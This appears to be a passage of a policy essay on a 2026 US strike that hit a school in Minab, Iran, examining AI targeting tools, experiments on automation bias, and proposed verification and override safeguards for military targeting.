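People immediately suspected AI because American forces had used the Maven Smart System heavily in the opening strikes, and Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. Investigators examined whether AI or other software was to blame, but officials told the Times that human error was more likely.

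Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, also blame people. They say the Guard compound would have been a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance from a list the military has compiled over decades. By their account, AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally recheck the list in the last day or two before a strike and ask for a closer comparison of images if something seemed odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one here.

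Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a web search could have revealed the school. That is true only if someone has told the software to search. A recommender that took its labels from the target database would have received the same "military" label for the school building as the officers did. Some targeting experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would probably have flagged this school. But an armed group can add a false clinic to a public map, so a mismatch should lead to a fresh look at the building rather than automatically rule it out as a target.

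On the public evidence, AI did not put the school on the target list, but it may have contributed by enabling strikes on so many places so quickly that checking fell behind. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls for a congressional hearing covering AI's role in choosing targets. It also rejects the idea of "a blameless mistake", because the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

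### Experiments on trusting a machine

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. The opposite habit, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

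Neither name fully describes Minab. If the reports are right, commanders accepted the database's label but rejected its warning that the label was old, and both choices led towards striking.

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the plane hidden and seven or ten seconds for each picture.

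Participants gave a first answer and then, in most rounds, received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst. A label said the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

In the full sample, people were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested. Automation bias also depended on how much they knew about AI. People who knew the least tended to be averse to the adviser, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

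Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Share of these in which a person switched to wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
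| Share in which a person didn't switch although the advice was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the best guide to automation bias because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of it. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often.

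The 45% is probably weak evidence that people are averse to good advice, though Kahn and colleagues read it as strong evidence. They count a person as following advice only if the person changes an answer, and their total seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. Someone who was already right and stayed right would then count as having rejected the advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of those, or about 1,560, which is close to the actual total of 1,592.

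Even the difference between the groups has more than one explanation. The public scored 52% in the practice rounds, where guessing would score 50%. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so some of what looks like bias may be a reasonable response to not knowing. The adjustment for practice scores should remove part of this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets had also had three more years to get used to AI. Participants' mistakes put no lives at risk, and a cadet's only reward was a tiny course bonus for finishing the survey.

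The effect of the labels is the result most relevant to designing warnings. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested as when it was labelled still being tested. Young, university-educated members of the public hardly reacted to the label. Cadets thus seem to use information about reliability when they get it. In this experiment the information was worthless, because advisers labelled well tested were wrong as often as the others. Training officers to respect a confidence display also makes them easier to steer for an opponent who can manipulate the displayed confidence.

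Neither experiment showed people a separate probability for each picture, as a decision support system would. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence for each case helped people to trust it when it was likely to be right. The decisions people made with the model didn't improve, probably because they knew little that the model didn't. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right.

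Those participants could benefit from doubt because they had another way to reach an answer. An officer who sees "record ten years old" beside a building in Minab has no independent idea of what the building is, and can only go ahead or ask someone to look. This fits a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the most effective designs make people check the machine's output independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

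The experiments also covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. They couldn't test the other kind, failing to act because the machine has raised no alarm. Anyone who opened the target record in Minab and found no mention of a school was in that position.

### A bad display or a bad deadline?

One explanation of the Minab strike is that nobody who approved it saw a warning specific enough to stop them. Common Dreams quotes CNN's report that officials were told the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", but a warning like that can apply to hundreds of targets at once.

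Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, and 400 of them carry an accurate warning about their age. Five of the 400 have become schools or clinics, but the warning doesn't help identify which five. Ignoring the warning and striking any one of the 400 carries a 1.25% chance of hitting a school or clinic, which may seem low enough on the first day of a war, but a commander who strikes all 400 hits all five.

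Few officers would probably have approved the target if the display had shown the 2013 satellite image beside the latest one, with the analyst's 2019 note underneath. The military had the images and the note, so this was largely a problem of connecting systems. In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Kaine (2026) asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and how the target is reviewed afterwards.

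The other explanation is that commanders under enough pressure will click through any warning. CNN's sources say Pentagon leaders pressed officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. The staff whose job was to raise objections had shrunk. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told Associated Press that cuts there had stopped updates to the lists of sites that forces must not strike, which were already known to be out of date. Rose and Allam report that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme.

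People could also see what happened to those who brought bad news. In 2025 a DIA assessment that contradicted Trump's claims about American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered the agency's usual detailed review of Minab by early July, and Central Command restricted what investigators had learned from interviews to a handful of officers. A US official told CNN that the wider investigation had replaced the review. Either way, commanders still bombing Iran couldn't learn from the interviews.

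The record was still wrong after 2019 even though there had been years without a war in which to correct it, so pressure can't explain that error. Commanders also ignored a warning they did receive, which poor connections between databases can't explain. Pressure seems the more serious problem, because a fresh look at the building would have revealed the school even if the analyst's note had never existed.

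There was probably time to compare old and new images of each site. If each comparison takes an analyst an hour, checking 400 fixed sites takes 400 hours, or a 40-hour week for ten analysts. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Time was short on the eve of the strikes partly because of earlier choices about what to check and how many people to employ.

A patient opponent could exploit the same neglect without forging anything. If an armed group learns that an army hasn't checked its list of clinics for ten years, it can put its rockets in a former clinic that the list still protects from attack.

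### Rechecks, blocks and signatures

If the display was at fault, the remedy is to connect the databases and make each warning refer to a particular building. If pressure was at fault, the software also has to make going ahead harder than checking.

Under forced re-verification, a target can't move forward until someone has examined recent evidence about it. Minab shows how this can fail. Reviewers looked at the site several times, and according to Kaine's letter it "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. A reviewer who sees a walled building in a file marked "naval facility" may well take it for a naval facility. It would be better to show the reviewer the image without the old label and ask what the building is. If the answer differed from the record, the target would go back for investigation.

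An army can also test whether its reviewers are looking carefully by slipping pictures of 20 known schools and clinics into a batch of 400 checks. If reviewers pass six of them as military, the check misses about 30% of such buildings, and a commander should know that before relying on it.

If a system only warns that a target's record is stale, the strike goes ahead unless someone stops it, whereas a block keeps the target off the list until someone supplies recent evidence. The record's age should be counted from the last time anyone observed the building. If it were counted from the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake would make a ten-year-old record look new.

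A block would have few drawbacks for a target like the base in Minab, which planners could have checked weeks ahead. It would have more for a launcher that is about to fire, so commanders would reasonably want an exception there. The exception should depend on something they can observe, such as a launcher being raised. An exception for anything "urgent" would have let through every target on the first day of the war. Opponents could also exploit a block. If any visible change at a site triggers it, a group can put up a fence to get its rocket store off the list. Planners should therefore respond to a change by quickly sending a drone to the building, without assuming the site has become harmless.

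The third rule is that a named person must approve each override and give a reason. One signature shouldn't cover a whole list. Overriding 400 warnings at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours, so checking some of the buildings may look easier. The officer at the keyboard is often the wrong person to sign. If a superior demands 1,000 targets by the morning, the superior should sign for the records that the deadline left unchecked. Otherwise a junior officer takes the blame for the superior's choice.

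Requiring a signature to override a warning only changes behaviour if someone independent reads the record afterwards. Commanders who want speed won't punish a subordinate for acting quickly, and the Pentagon has kept its own findings on Minab from Congress for months. So the override records would have to go automatically to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, before anyone knows which strikes went wrong.
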